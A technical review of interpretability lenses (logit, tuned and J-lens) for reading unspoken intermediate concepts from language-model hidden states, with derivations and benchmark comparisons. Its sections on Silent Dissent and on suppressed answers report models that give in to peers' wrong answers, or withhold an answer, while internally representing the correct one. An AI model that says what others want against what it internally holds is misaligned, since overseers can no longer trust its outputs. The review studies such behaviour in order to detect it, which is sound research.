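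Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made this distinction precise for the last layer, where the hidden state meets the unembedding. They treat a concept as a contrast that can vary on its own, such as male versus female. Its *unembedding representation* $u_c$ is the direction shared by differences between output words, such as $w_{\text{queen}} - w_{\text{king}}$ and $w_{\text{woman}} - w_{\text{man}}$. Its *embedding representation* $e_c$ is the direction shared by differences between hidden states, for example those after "She is the monarch of England," and "He is the monarch of England,". The two contexts must differ in nothing else that the model could express independently. ("Embedding" here means the vector for a whole context, and has nothing to do with the input embedding table.)

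The softmax makes the role of $u_c$ easy to see, because the denominators cancel in a ratio of probabilities:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = (w_{\text{queen}} - w_{\text{king}})\cdot h.$$

If the output is one of these two words, the component of $h$ along $u_c$ determines the odds, so $u_c$ is the direction for measuring the concept. Park and colleagues prove that $e_c \cdot u_c > 0$, while $e_c \cdot u_z = 0$ for any concept $z$ that can vary independently of $c$. Adding $e_c$ to the hidden state therefore raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi" over "king", so $e_c$ is the vector to use for interventions.

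The two vectors need not be parallel, and the output probabilities do not determine the angle between them. If we replace every row $w_v$ with $B w_v$ and every hidden state $h$ with $(B^{-1})^\top h$, where $B$ is any invertible matrix, all the products $w_v \cdot h$ stay the same and so do the predictions, but the cosine between $u_c$ and $e_c$ can change to almost any positive value. More generally, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the claim that models represent concepts linearly as a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. Cosine similarity stays the same under a rotation but not under a general change of coordinates. Weight decay and normalization favour some coordinates over others, so real models are less arbitrary than this argument suggests, but neither gives a reason why an ordinary angle should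 measure similarity of meaning.

Park and colleagues propose a conversion between a concept's vocabulary direction $u_c$ and its activation direction $e_c$. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows over the vocabulary, then $e_c = C^{-1} u_c$, up to scale. The argument assumes that knowing whether a random vocabulary word is French does little to help predict whether it refers to a woman. In symbols, $e_c^\top C\, e_z = 0$ for independent concepts $c$ and $z$. Since $e_c \cdot u_z$ must also be zero, taking $u_z = C e_z$ satisfies both conditions. Other choices are possible, and they give no principle for preferring this one.

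They tested the conversion on LLaMA-2 7B and found that independent concepts were roughly perpendicular under the new measure. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that such perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. This is a fair objection to the experiment, since unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, but it doesn't affect the distinction between measuring and adding.

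### How Stein's lemma connects gradients to averages

The J-lens vector and $\Sigma^{-1} m_c$ are both vectors for measuring, but the J-lens vector comes from derivatives and $\Sigma^{-1} m_c$ comes from averages over texts. Stein's lemma gives conditions under which they agree.

Let $g(h)$ be some number that depends smoothly on the hidden state, for instance the probability that the model goes on to say "spider", and let $p(h)$ be the density of hidden states. The average gradient of $g$ is

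$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(h)] = \int \nabla g(h)\, p(h)\, dh = -\int g(h)\, \nabla p(h)\, dh = -\mathbb{E}[g(h)\, \nabla \log p(h)].$$

The middle step is integration by parts, which requires $g(h)\,p(h)$ to vanish far from the origin. The last step uses $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$. Nothing so far assumes any particular distribution. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then $\nabla \log p(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)$, and therefore

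$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(h)] = \Sigma^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[(h-\mu)\, g(h)] = \Sigma^{-1}\, \mathrm{Cov}(h, g(h)).$$

Now let $g(h)$ be the probability of concept $c$ given $h$. Averaging hidden states with these probabilities as weights gives the mean over the texts where $c$ occurs, so the covariance equals $P(c)\,(\mu_c - \mu)$ and

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(h)] = P(c)\, \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_c - \mu).$$

The left side is an average slope of a probability. This is close to what the J-lens computes, though the J-lens takes slopes of the final hidden state and then applies the unembedding. The right side is a mean difference times the inverse covariance. Under these assumptions, a researcher could find the J-lens direction for a word by collecting texts, without computing gradients.

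Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, apply the lemma to every coordinate of the output at once. If $f(h)$ is the average final hidden state that follows from $h$, then for Gaussian $h$

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\, \Sigma^{-1} = W^*,$$

where $W^*$ is the matrix that ordinary least squares would give for predicting the output from $h$. They conclude that the J-lens approximates the best linear prediction of the model's future output.

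### Where the link breaks

Real hidden states aren't Gaussian. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object to the argument on this ground, citing the heavy tails of hidden states and the few activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues accept that the link is approximate and work out the gap. Write the true $\nabla \log p(h)$ as the Gaussian expression plus a remainder $\delta(h)$. Substituting this into the general formula gives

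$$W^* - \mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h) - \mathbb{E}f(h))\, \delta(h)^\top\big].$$

The gap is large when the output varies together with the departure from Gaussianity. If the later layers were exactly linear, the gap would be zero for any distribution, because the slope would be the same everywhere.

A second error comes from curvature, because even $W^*$ cannot reproduce a curved function. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrink as the layer gets closer to the output. They offer this as the reason the J-lens fails in early layers. Their total is better read as a trend than as an amount, because they add the squared entries of the gap matrix to the curvature error without weighting them by variance. A gap in a coordinate with variance 100 adds 100 times as much error as the same gap in a coordinate with variance 1, so the correct extra term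 is $\mathrm{tr}(D \Sigma D^\top)$, where $D$ is the gap matrix.

The derivation also treats the output as a function of $h$ alone. In a transformer, the final hidden state also depends on every earlier position, because later layers can attend to them. The Anthropic researchers mention this when they use Stein's lemma to motivate the template lens.

If the link were exact, the J-lens would be a regression on the model's output, which is close to what a tuned lens is. But of the three lenses, the J-lens agreed least with Sonnet 4.5's own next-token predictions through most of the network. Its designers consider this a strength because they want intermediate concepts. Anything the J-lens adds must therefore come from where the assumptions behind an exact link fail.

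### Why regression runs ahead to the answer

Take the position of the final "is" in the prompt about the animal that spins webs. Let $x$ be the strength of "spider" in the hidden state there, and $z$ some information at an earlier position that later layers will fetch. Suppose the eventual score for "8" is

$$y = a x + b z.$$

A regression of $y$ on $x$ has the slope

$$a + b\, \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, z)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)},$$

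while the Jacobian, which holds $z$ fixed, gives $a$. Texts about spiders tend to have both $x$ and $z$, so the regression credits the hidden state at "is" with content that arrives later from somewhere else. With $a = 0$, the hidden state has no influence on the score for "8", and a regression would still find "8" in it. This is the familiar problem of an omitted variable, and it arises even if everything is Gaussian.

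The two methods differ even more when a layer's response has a sharp nonlinear step. Suppose $x$ is 0 in half of all texts and 1 in the other half, and a later layer writes "8" at full strength whenever $x$ exceeds 0.5, with a steep but smooth transition. Then "8" is present exactly when "spider" is, so the regression slope is 1. But the average Jacobian is zero, because a tiny change from $x = 0$ or $x = 1$ doesn't cross the threshold. If $x$ instead followed a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, many values would fall near the threshold, and both methods would give about 0.8, since Stein's lemma implies that they agree for Gaussian inputs.

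A tuned lens minimizes a different loss from least squares, but it also learns from whatever in $h$ predicts the output. This fits the Anthropic researchers' complaint that it tends to skip to the answer. They sometimes saw the template lens do the same, which makes sense because it also comes from averages over texts. The Jacobian can cause the same problem. If later layers turn "spider" into "8" through a gradual step with slope $a$, the J-lens vector for "8" will have a component along "spider", so "8" may appear in the readout before the model has computed it.

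### One concept, two nearly perpendicular vectors

Now suppose the model measures a concept with the vector $r = (0.1, 1)$, and the hidden states have covariance

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and the second of 1. If the concept's probability depends on $h$ only through $r \cdot h$, its gradient always points along $r$, and Stein's lemma says that $\Sigma^{-1} m_c$ is proportional to $r$. The mean difference itself is therefore proportional to

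$$\Sigma r = (100 \times 0.1,\ 1 \times 1) = (10, 1).$$

The cosine between the two vectors is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 10 + 1 \times 1}{\sqrt{1.01}\,\sqrt{101}} = \frac{2}{10.1} \approx 0.198,$$

and its square is about 0.04. Someone who asked what share of the concept vector lies along the measuring direction would get 4%, and might conclude that the vocabulary-style direction misses 96% of the concept. There is only one concept here and one mechanism that uses it. The weight on the first coordinate is small because that coordinate takes large values, and the same large values dominate the average over texts.

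The agreement becomes visible after whitening, which replaces $h$ with $\Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu)$ so that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated. In this example, whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, so the mean difference becomes $(1, 1)$. The measuring vector's first entry must be multiplied by 10 to keep the scores the same, so that vector also becomes $(1, 1)$.

The example is also the worst case for this covariance. For any $r$, the squared cosine between $r$ and $\Sigma r$ is at least $4\kappa/(1+\kappa)^2$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest along any direction. This bound is 0.039 for $\kappa = 100$ and 0.0004 for $\kappa = 10{,}000$. Low overlaps between the two kinds of vector are therefore unsurprising, given the outlying coordinates that Timkey and van Schijndel found. The same caution applies to the small share of a concept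 vector that lies inside the J-space.

Subtracting the component of $(10, 1)$ along $r$ leaves about $(9.8, -0.98)$, the remaining 96%. Texts about the concept have more of this remainder on average, but adding it to a hidden state leaves $r \cdot h$ unchanged. In a real model, another part of the model might use it, but only an intervention could show whether it does.

### What survives the averaging

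Ostrow and colleagues offer an account of the J-lens that doesn't need Gaussian activations. They consider nudging the hidden state in a direction $v$ of length 1 and factor the size of the average response:

$$\lVert J v \rVert = a(v)\; \rho_\tau(v)\; \rho_c(v).$$

The first factor, $a(v)$, is the typical size of the effect on later outputs. The others lie between 0 and 1 and measure consistency. If the effect points the same way at every later position, $\rho_\tau = 1$, and if it points the same way in every context, $\rho_c = 1$. Effects that point in different directions cancel in the average, even if each one is strong. A document's topic should score high on consistency, and a word's part of speech should score low.

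A concept can affect every output and still be absent from the J-lens if its effect reverses with the context. In a two-dimensional example, suppose a nudge to the first coordinate always has effect $s$, while a nudge to the second has effect $+s$ or $-s$, with the sign alternating between positions and starting at random in each context. Both coordinates affect every output equally strongly, but the second coordinate's effects cancel in the average Jacobian, so every J-lens vector points along the first. If the first coordinate has variance $\beta$ and the second has variance 1, the J-lens vectors account for $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of the variance. This share is 1% when $\beta = 0.01$ and 99% when $\beta = 99$, though neither coordinate's effect on the output has changed.

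Ostrow and colleagues tested their account on two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences, in which three hidden variables differed in how long they lasted, how fast they rotated, or how much their meaning depended on context. The J-lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in almost every run. Contrary to prediction, however, a variable designed to have no consistency across contexts scored well above zero in the trained networks. The researchers suggest that transformers may be biased towards information that doesn't depend on context. Because these are toy models, the results are stronger evidence for the mathematics than for which concepts the J-lens will miss in a large model.

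The average also gives some positions much more influence than others. Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions in Qwen3-8B and found that a small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs linked a position to its own output or a neighbour's. Others involved a few positions that either influenced many later positions or were influenced by many earlier ones.

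### What the unembedding barely registers

The unembedding has weak directions of its own. Its singular value decomposition splits the scores into separate channels:

$$W_U h = \sum_i s_i\, (v_i \cdot h)\, a_i.$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the hidden state, each $a_i$ is a pattern of scores over the vocabulary, and the singular value $s_i$ is how strongly a component along $v_i$ produces the pattern $a_i$. If $s_i$ is tiny, even a large component along $v_i$ can have almost no effect on any token's score.

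In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in the LLaMA 2 models and called what they carry "dark signals". In the 13-billion-parameter model, these directions make up 256 of the 5,120 dimensions. Cancedda expected them to hold long-range information about the text without disturbing the next prediction. Removing them did badly damage the model's predictions, but for a different reason.

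An attention head must distribute a fixed total of attention, even when nothing in the text is relevant. Models learn to send the excess to the token that marks the beginning of the text, called an attention sink. In LLaMA 2 13B, the MLP at layer 3 writes a very large and almost entirely dark vector at that position, and the vector stays there until the last few layers. When Cancedda replaced the dark components at all other positions with those from unrelated texts, the characteristic damage disappeared. Removing the dark components at the first position alone brought the damage back. A filter that kept the dark directions but removed another 25% of the spectrum after layer 12 raised the average loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

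A logit lens can therefore miss something the model depends on, although in this case it missed part of the model's internal mechanism rather than a hidden thought. The experiment measured average loss on ordinary text, which might not reveal a rarely used concept in the same directions. Some other tokens that attracted a lot of attention also had strong dark components, and their purpose remained unclear. A large dark component also affects the readout indirectly. It makes the hidden state longer, so normalization shrinks the rest of the state, which flattens the probabilities without changing the ranking.

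The J-lens misses a different set of directions, those that the average Jacobian maps to nearly zero or into the dark part of the final layer. It will detect a direction that is dark at layer 20 if later layers consistently turn it into one that the unembedding maps to large changes in the logits.

### Common words and long rows

At the opposite end of the spectrum, Cancedda found one singular value far larger than the rest, and its direction closely tracked how common a token is. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, show how such a direction affects predictions. They fitted a single vector $d$ so that $W_U d$ matches the logarithm of each token's frequency, up to a constant. This worked well in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models of 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. Any vector $y$ that meets the unembedding then splits into $\lambda d$ and a part perpendicular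 to $d$, and the probabilities take the form

$$p_v \propto (\text{frequency of } v)^{\lambda} \times (\text{a factor from the rest of } y).$$

Suppose "the" is 5,000 times as common as "spider". With $\lambda = 1$, "the" starts $\ln 5000 \approx 8.5$ points ahead, and the rest of the vector must favour "spider" by more than that for "spider" to rank first. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the lead is about 2.6 points. Liu and colleagues found that $\lambda$ is high at the start of a passage, falls as the text becomes more informative, and jumps when the topic changes abruptly. In Llama 3.1 70B it fell below zero, which penalizes common words. They measured $\lambda$ at the last layer, but the split applies to any vector that a lens multiplies by $W_U$. If a middle-layer state has a large component along $d$, the lens will list commas and articles, whatever else the state contains. The split isn't unique.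 It relies on ordinary perpendicularity, and the part perpendicular to $d$ can still favour common words.

In some older models, the preference for common words comes from the readout. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) traces it to a constant vector that the output stage of GPT-2 and BERT adds after normalizing. In BERT, the hidden states before that stage were almost perpendicular to this vector, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08. A logit lens that includes the constant gives common words the same boost at every layer, even if the hidden state contains no preference for them.

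Such distortions can be large. Belrose and colleagues compared how often the logit lens and the final layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B favoured each token over a whole dataset. The two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, against 0.0068 bits between the outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters. The tuned lens removes much of this through its learned constant. The J-lens has no such correction, and its scores contain a constant of their own:

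$$w_v \cdot J h = w_v \cdot J\mu + w_v \cdot J(h - \mu).$$

The first term depends only on the average hidden state $\mu$. Because hidden states tend to share a large common component, some tokens can rank high in every text.

Scores also depend on vector length, because each score is the product of the hidden state's length, the row's length and the cosine between them. If $h$ has length 1, a row of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6 scores 0.6, while a row of length 2 with a cosine of 0.4 scores 0.8 and ranks higher. When the hidden state has little to do with any token, the scores are close to noise, and the longest rows are overrepresented at both the top and the bottom of the list. Ranking by cosine removes the effect of row length but brings back the dependence on coordinates.

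One remedy is to compare each token's score with the same token's scores on ordinary text. For a lens vector $r_v$, that means ranking tokens by

$$\frac{r_v \cdot (h - \mu)}{\sqrt{r_v^\top \Sigma\, r_v}}.$$

This cancels both the constant boost and the length of the vector, and it gives the same result in any coordinate system. A token then ranks high when its score is unusual for that token, which may help find intermediates that the model doesn't output. The ranking is worse for predicting the model's next token, because common words are more likely.

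## Tests in which the hidden intermediate step is known

Judging whether a lens has found the right word requires knowing what that word is. Researchers can write prompts that a model can hardly answer without a particular intermediate step, then check whether that step appears in the readout. The large tests of this kind date from 2026. The main earlier comparison scored lenses on how well they predicted the model's output, but a lens can score very well on that measure while showing almost no intermediate steps.

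### Lenses judged by the next token

The logit lens was discovered on GPT-2. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues found that it worked reasonably well on that model but gave no plausible predictions in many layers of GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M, all open models of a similar design. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the top tokens made no sense before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the one the model had just read, whereas input tokens had been almost absent from the top tokens for GPT-2. A high-ranking word could therefore be a prediction of the next token in one model and a repeat of the token just read in another.

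The tuned lens solved this problem by its designers' standard, which was how closely a lens's predictions match the actual text. It did better than the logit lens in every model family they tried. But that standard doesn't test whether a lens finds intermediate steps. On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, a lens that gave "8" at every layer would get an excellent score without showing an overseer the intermediate step, "spider."

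### Six sets of prompts

Anthropic researchers assembled six sets of prompts for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Each prompt has a known intermediate step that is unspoken and a single token long. The researchers looked for this token at one chosen position per prompt.

| Prompts | The kind of word a lens should find | J-lens's lead over the logit lens |
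|---|---|---|
| Multihop | a linking fact, such as "Mars" on the way to "red" | modest |
| Association | a concept that a passage suggests without naming it | modest |
| Multilingual | an English word such as "big" on the way to a Chinese answer | substantial |
| Order of operations | a partial result in a sum | substantial |
| Poetry | the rhyme planned for the end of the next line | substantial |
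| Typo | the word that a misspelling stands for | substantial |

The score starts from the best rank $r$ that the concept reaches at any layer. Pass@$k$ is the fraction of concepts with $r \leq k$. To get a single number, the researchers plotted pass@$k$ against $\log k$ and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens which always ranks the concept first scores 1. If $k$ runs from 1 to $K$, this amounts to averaging

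$$1 - \frac{\ln r}{\ln K}$$

over the concepts, with zero for any concept ranked below $K$. With $K = 100$, concepts at ranks 1, 4 and 60 contribute 1, 0.70 and 0.11, for a score of 0.60. Falling from 1st to 10th costs as much as falling from 10th to 100th.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worst overall. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on association and poetry, where the next token is a period or a line break. Even a perfect prediction of that token would not reveal the concept.

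When the researchers instead measured agreement with the model's own next-token distribution, the order reversed. The tuned lens was the best predictor at every depth, and the J-lens was the worst through most of the network. The reversal makes sense given how the prompts were chosen. A lens that matched the final output perfectly at every layer would rank each intermediate where that output ranks it, and the researchers had picked intermediates that the model was not about to say. Training a lens to match the output pushes it towards this result.

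On one multihop prompt, for example, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network, with "Mars" lower in its list at some layers. The hidden state contained the information about "Mars", and the tuned lens's map preserved some of it, but the lens ranked likely outputs above it.

The lenses also differed in where they worked:

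| Share of the network's depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | noise | guesses that barely depend on the hidden state | noise |
| 38–58% | mostly fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | the eventual output | intermediates begin to appear |
| 62–92% | many of the same intermediates as the J-lens | the eventual output | intermediates |
| Last few layers | next token | next token | next token |

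Pass@$k$ uses only the best layer, so a lens that shows "Mars" at one late layer gets the same credit as a lens that shows it across half the network. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda suggests that this understates the J-lens's practical advantage, because intermediates probably remain in the hidden state until late layers, where the logit lens works well. Nanda also points to the paper's comparison of J-lens variants, in which a J-lens built only from effects on the present token scored just slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the gain in these scores therefore comes from including effects on later tokens. This fits the earlier example of "basketball", which a model retrieves at "Michael Jordan" although it is unlikely to be the next word.

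### Partial results in a sum

The paper's clearest example of intermediate steps appearing in order comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The sum in brackets is 21, and doubling it gives 42. In the J-lens readout at the final position, all three numbers were absent for about the first third of the network. They then rose together until around 71% of the depth, where they separated and 21 ranked first. The number 42 ranked first about 8 percentage points deeper, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

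The order is hard to explain unless the model computed the sum in steps. The joint rise is weaker evidence, because it might reflect a general boost to number words once the model recognizes an arithmetic problem. When Sonnet 4.5 had to count the characters in a 40-character line, for instance, the J-lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". Someone who read the Opus example at a single layer early in that rise, without knowing the answer, would have had little basis for picking out 21. The example also depends on the tokenizer having a token for each of these numbers.

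These tests measure how often a lens finds a word that researchers are already looking for, but not how often it ranks a misleading word first. The Anthropic researchers acknowledge that they could not interpret the top tokens at some positions and layers. They don't know whether these readouts are noise from the averaging, concepts with no single-token name, or real content that they failed to recognize. They also have not measured how common these readouts are.

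### Comparison with wrong answers

One way to limit misleading hits is to check whether a readout that contains the correct intermediate word, such as "Texas" for Dallas, also contains a wrong word of the same kind, such as "California". *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) ran this check on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, using prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It kept the 25 US and 30 international prompts that the model answered correctly.

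At the city's own token, the correct state entered the J-lens's top five words at a median of layer 7 and the logit lens's top five at a median of layer 22. For countries, the medians were layers 15 and 24. A state from one of the other US prompts never entered either lens's top five at the city token. At the final "is", such a state appeared in the top five for up to 16% of prompts, so finding the correct state there is weaker evidence.

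The J-lens's lead over the logit lens was much smaller when the target was the final answer. Zahedi and colleagues also asked the model to reason step by step and looked for its eventual answer in the hidden states of the question, before it had written any reasoning. On questions that needed two facts, the J-lens ranked the answer first for 43% and the logit lens for 39%. Both ranked a plausible wrong answer first for at most 5%. When both methods found an answer, the J-lens typically found it only a layer or two earlier. On puzzles about putting objects in order, the lenses ranked the right answer first in 5% to 7% of cases and the wrong one in 16% to 20%. Without the wrong answer for comparison, the few correct hits might have looked like early signs of a solution.

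Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, registered their predictions and layer choices before collecting test data on four open models. Their prompts had the form "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", and they used only facts for which a model could complete both each step and the whole statement. After the model answered, scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. The score was the share of cases in which the correct country (or other linking entity) appeared in the top 100 tokens, minus the share for an unrelated entity of the same type.

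When the models gave in to their peers, the J-lens scored 0.85 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 in Qwen3.6-27B, 0.24 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.03 in Llama-3.1-8B. The logit lens scored 0.06 or less in the first three. The J-lens appears to do much better in three of the four models, but two choices affect this result.

The first is the cut-off. Suppose the J-lens ranks "Spain" 90th and the logit lens ranks it 110th. With a cut-off of 100, only the J-lens gets credit, though a reader would have learned nothing from either list. Ni and Zou had planned to use the top 10, but on their development data for Qwen3.5-4B no layer qualified, so they moved to the top 100 before running any test. Without a cut-off, the logit lens also ranked the linking entity above the control. The gap between the two was about as large with the logit lens as with the J-lens in Qwen3.6-27B, and slightly larger with the logit lens in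 Gemma.

The choice of layers also affects what these tests can show. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou selected layers where the J-lens had already beaten the logit lens on other facts, so those tests show whether its lead persists under pressure but not how large it is in general. For Gemma, they chose layers without reference to the logit lens. The two lenses scored nearly the same when the model answered alone (0.82 and 0.78) and differed clearly only after it had given in.

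A smaller comparison gives weak evidence in the same direction. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) counted the prompts on which each lens detected an answer that the Italian model Minerva-7B had suppressed. In early layers, the J-lens alone found six and the logit lens alone found four, a difference that looks like noise. In the later intermediate layers, the J-lens alone found four and the logit lens alone found none. If each disagreement were a coin toss, a split that one-sided would still occur one time in eight.

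### When the "known" step may not be needed

All of these scores rely on the model taking the intermediate step, which it may not do. On the US prompts in *MicroLens*, the state became readable before the capital in 92% of cases at the final position, as expected if the model takes two steps. On the international prompts, the capital became readable at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases. The model may have memorized a direct link from many well-known cities to the capital of their country. If so, it is not an error for a lens to show no country on such a prompt.

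The same difficulty affects a popular test prompt. *JLence*, a reproduction published on GitHub, asked four open models for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located and tracked the rank of "Paris". "Paris" is the final answer, and any model that has read about the Eiffel Tower associates the two directly. In the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, and the logit lens only at layer 31. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the J-lens already ranked "Paris" between 2nd and 4th at layers 7 to 13. The rank of "France", the intermediate step, is more informative. "France" was first at layer 6 in the small Qwen model and close behind "Paris" from layer 25 in Gemma, which is at least compatible with a step through the country.

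Nanda's team ran into this problem when they repeated the Anthropic tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a J-lens fitted on 25 prompts and new datasets suited to a weaker model. According to the review, the results for multilingual and typo prompts replicated. The association test scored poorly, but Nanda counts it as a success because the dataset accepted only one correct word per passage and related words ranked far above the rest. The multihop result looked weak but positive at first. However, replacing the answer's vector changed the output more effectively than replacing the intermediate's, so the result could have come from the similarity between pairs such as France and Paris. Nanda suspects that the facts were too easy. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which Nanda attributes to either a mistake by the team or the model's limited abilities.

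The weak multihop result agrees with Ni and Zou's work on the same model. They found that the J-lens showed the linking entity in at least half of correctly answered cases only at layer 62 of 64, where the two lenses did equally well. The lens and the prompts may each be partly at fault, but two teams with different data found little sign in this model of the clear intermediate steps that Anthropic reports in Claude's middle layers.

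Nanda scores readouts by the harmonic mean of the ranks, $n / \sum_i (1/r_i)$, which gives great weight to the best ranks. If one concept out of ten ranks first and the other nine rank 1,000th, the harmonic mean is 9.9, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the typical concept ranked in the top ten.

### Names are easier than ordinary words

At the position of the word "France", early layers must carry some information about which word it is, so the content of the hidden state is hardly in doubt. Zahedi and colleagues found that the J-lens ranked a country first or second at its own token from layer 1 onwards. But the ordinary words in their antonym and translation prompts typically ranked about 200th at layer 4. At the token "comfortable", the J-lens showed formatting tags through layer 12 and did not rank the word in its top five until layer 23.

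The difference seems to come from how many meanings a word has. Words with more senses in WordNet, a dictionary database, ranked worse, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for the antonym words and 0.71 for the translation words. "Flat" has 24 senses, while "decorative" has one. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to the averaging in the J-lens, which keeps only the effects a word has consistently across contexts. A name has much the same effects everywhere, while "flat" has different effects in texts about apartments, music and tyres. This explanation agrees with Ostrow and colleagues' account of effects that cancel, but correlations in two small word lists are limited support for it.

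Tests with a known intermediate step tend to use countries, cities and animals, because the facts about them are clear. The results may therefore overstate how well the J-lens works on words such as "trick" or "reward", which have several meanings and matter more to someone auditing a model.

### The failure on GPT-2

The J-lens did worst in an independent replication on GPT-2, which measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token over 60 prompts. The J-lens beat the logit lens at none of the 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 1 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, by a single rank. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens's median rank for that token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43 throughout.

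The replication provides little evidence about intermediate steps, because none of its prompts had a known one. It tested next-token recovery, on which the Anthropic researchers also rank the J-lens last, and it used GPT-2, on which the logit lens is known to work well.

A further test, on predicting future tokens, is harder to dismiss because the J-lens, unlike the logit lens, includes effects on later tokens. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens by 8 to 9 nats on each of the next five tokens. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a gap of 8 nats is a factor of about 3,000 in probability. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the nearest token to 7.3 for the furthest.

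A gap this large suggests that the lens is overconfident rather than that the content is missing. Spreading probability evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$ nats. GPT-2 small has a loss of roughly 3 nats when predicting the next token of ordinary text, and a middle-layer guess at a token five places ahead must do worse than that. A lens that trails by another 8 nats therefore does worse than an even spread, which is only possible if it puts almost all its probability on a few wrong tokens. The near-constant gap in GPT-2 small also suggests a general fault in the readout, since a lack of information about the coming text should matter less at greater distances. This kind of overconfidence greatly lowers the log-probability of the correct token, but the ranking of an intermediate doesn't depend on the overall scale of the scores.

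The replication first fitted the J-lens on only 30 sequences, but fitting it again on 150 barely changed the result. The Anthropic researchers also found that 10 prompts were enough for it to beat both other lenses on Sonnet 4.5, so too few fitting prompts probably doesn't explain the replication's result. The choice of which positions to average over mattered more. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text, where GPT-2 has some extremely large activations, improved the J-lens's mean early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, though it still lost at every layer.

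*Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis of GPT-2 medium, offers a more specific cause. The raw J-lens again trailed the logit lens on next tokens, even though the fit excluded the first 16 positions. The strongest channels of the average Jacobian amplified their input about ten times as much as the direct residual path, and they favoured punctuation and grammatical words. Replacing $J$ with $J + \lambda I$ improved the result at every layer. At layer 12 the corrected lens scored 0.294 against the logit lens's 0.275. The new score for a token is

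$$w_v \cdot (J + \lambda I)h = w_v \cdot Jh + \lambda\, w_v \cdot h,$$

so the correction simply adds a multiple of the logit lens's score (leaving normalization aside). It is no surprise that this moves the J-lens closer to the logit lens. The small lead at layer 12 would be more interesting, since a mixture can win only if the J-lens adds something, but it comes from one small model and some of the analysis used only 32 samples.

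Model size probably matters as well, and GPT-2 medium has only 355 million parameters. In *JLence*, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens on next-token agreement in the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In the 7-billion-parameter version the J-lens led, agreeing with the model's top prediction 10.7% of the time at layer 19, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. However, this trend doesn't hold for all larger models, because in the far larger Sonnet 4.5 the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses on this measure. Next-token agreement in middle layers seems to depend on the particular model, and it can't be used to tell whether a lens will find "spider".

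### High scores for empty readouts

The GPT-2 replication also shows how an uninformative readout can get a good rank-based score. Suppose a lens ignores the hidden state and always lists tokens from most to least common. If token frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the $r$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/r$, the 170 or so most common tokens make up half of all text. The next token's median rank in this fixed list would therefore be about 170 out of 50,257, which is far better than both chance and the J-lens's early layers in GPT-2 small.

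Part of the logit lens's score came from word frequency, because both lenses include a constant from GPT-2's output stage that favours common words. In the replication, that constant correlated at 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. Removing it worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The logit lens still did better at every layer, so frequency does not explain the gap between the two lenses, but it does explain much of the early layers' apparent success.

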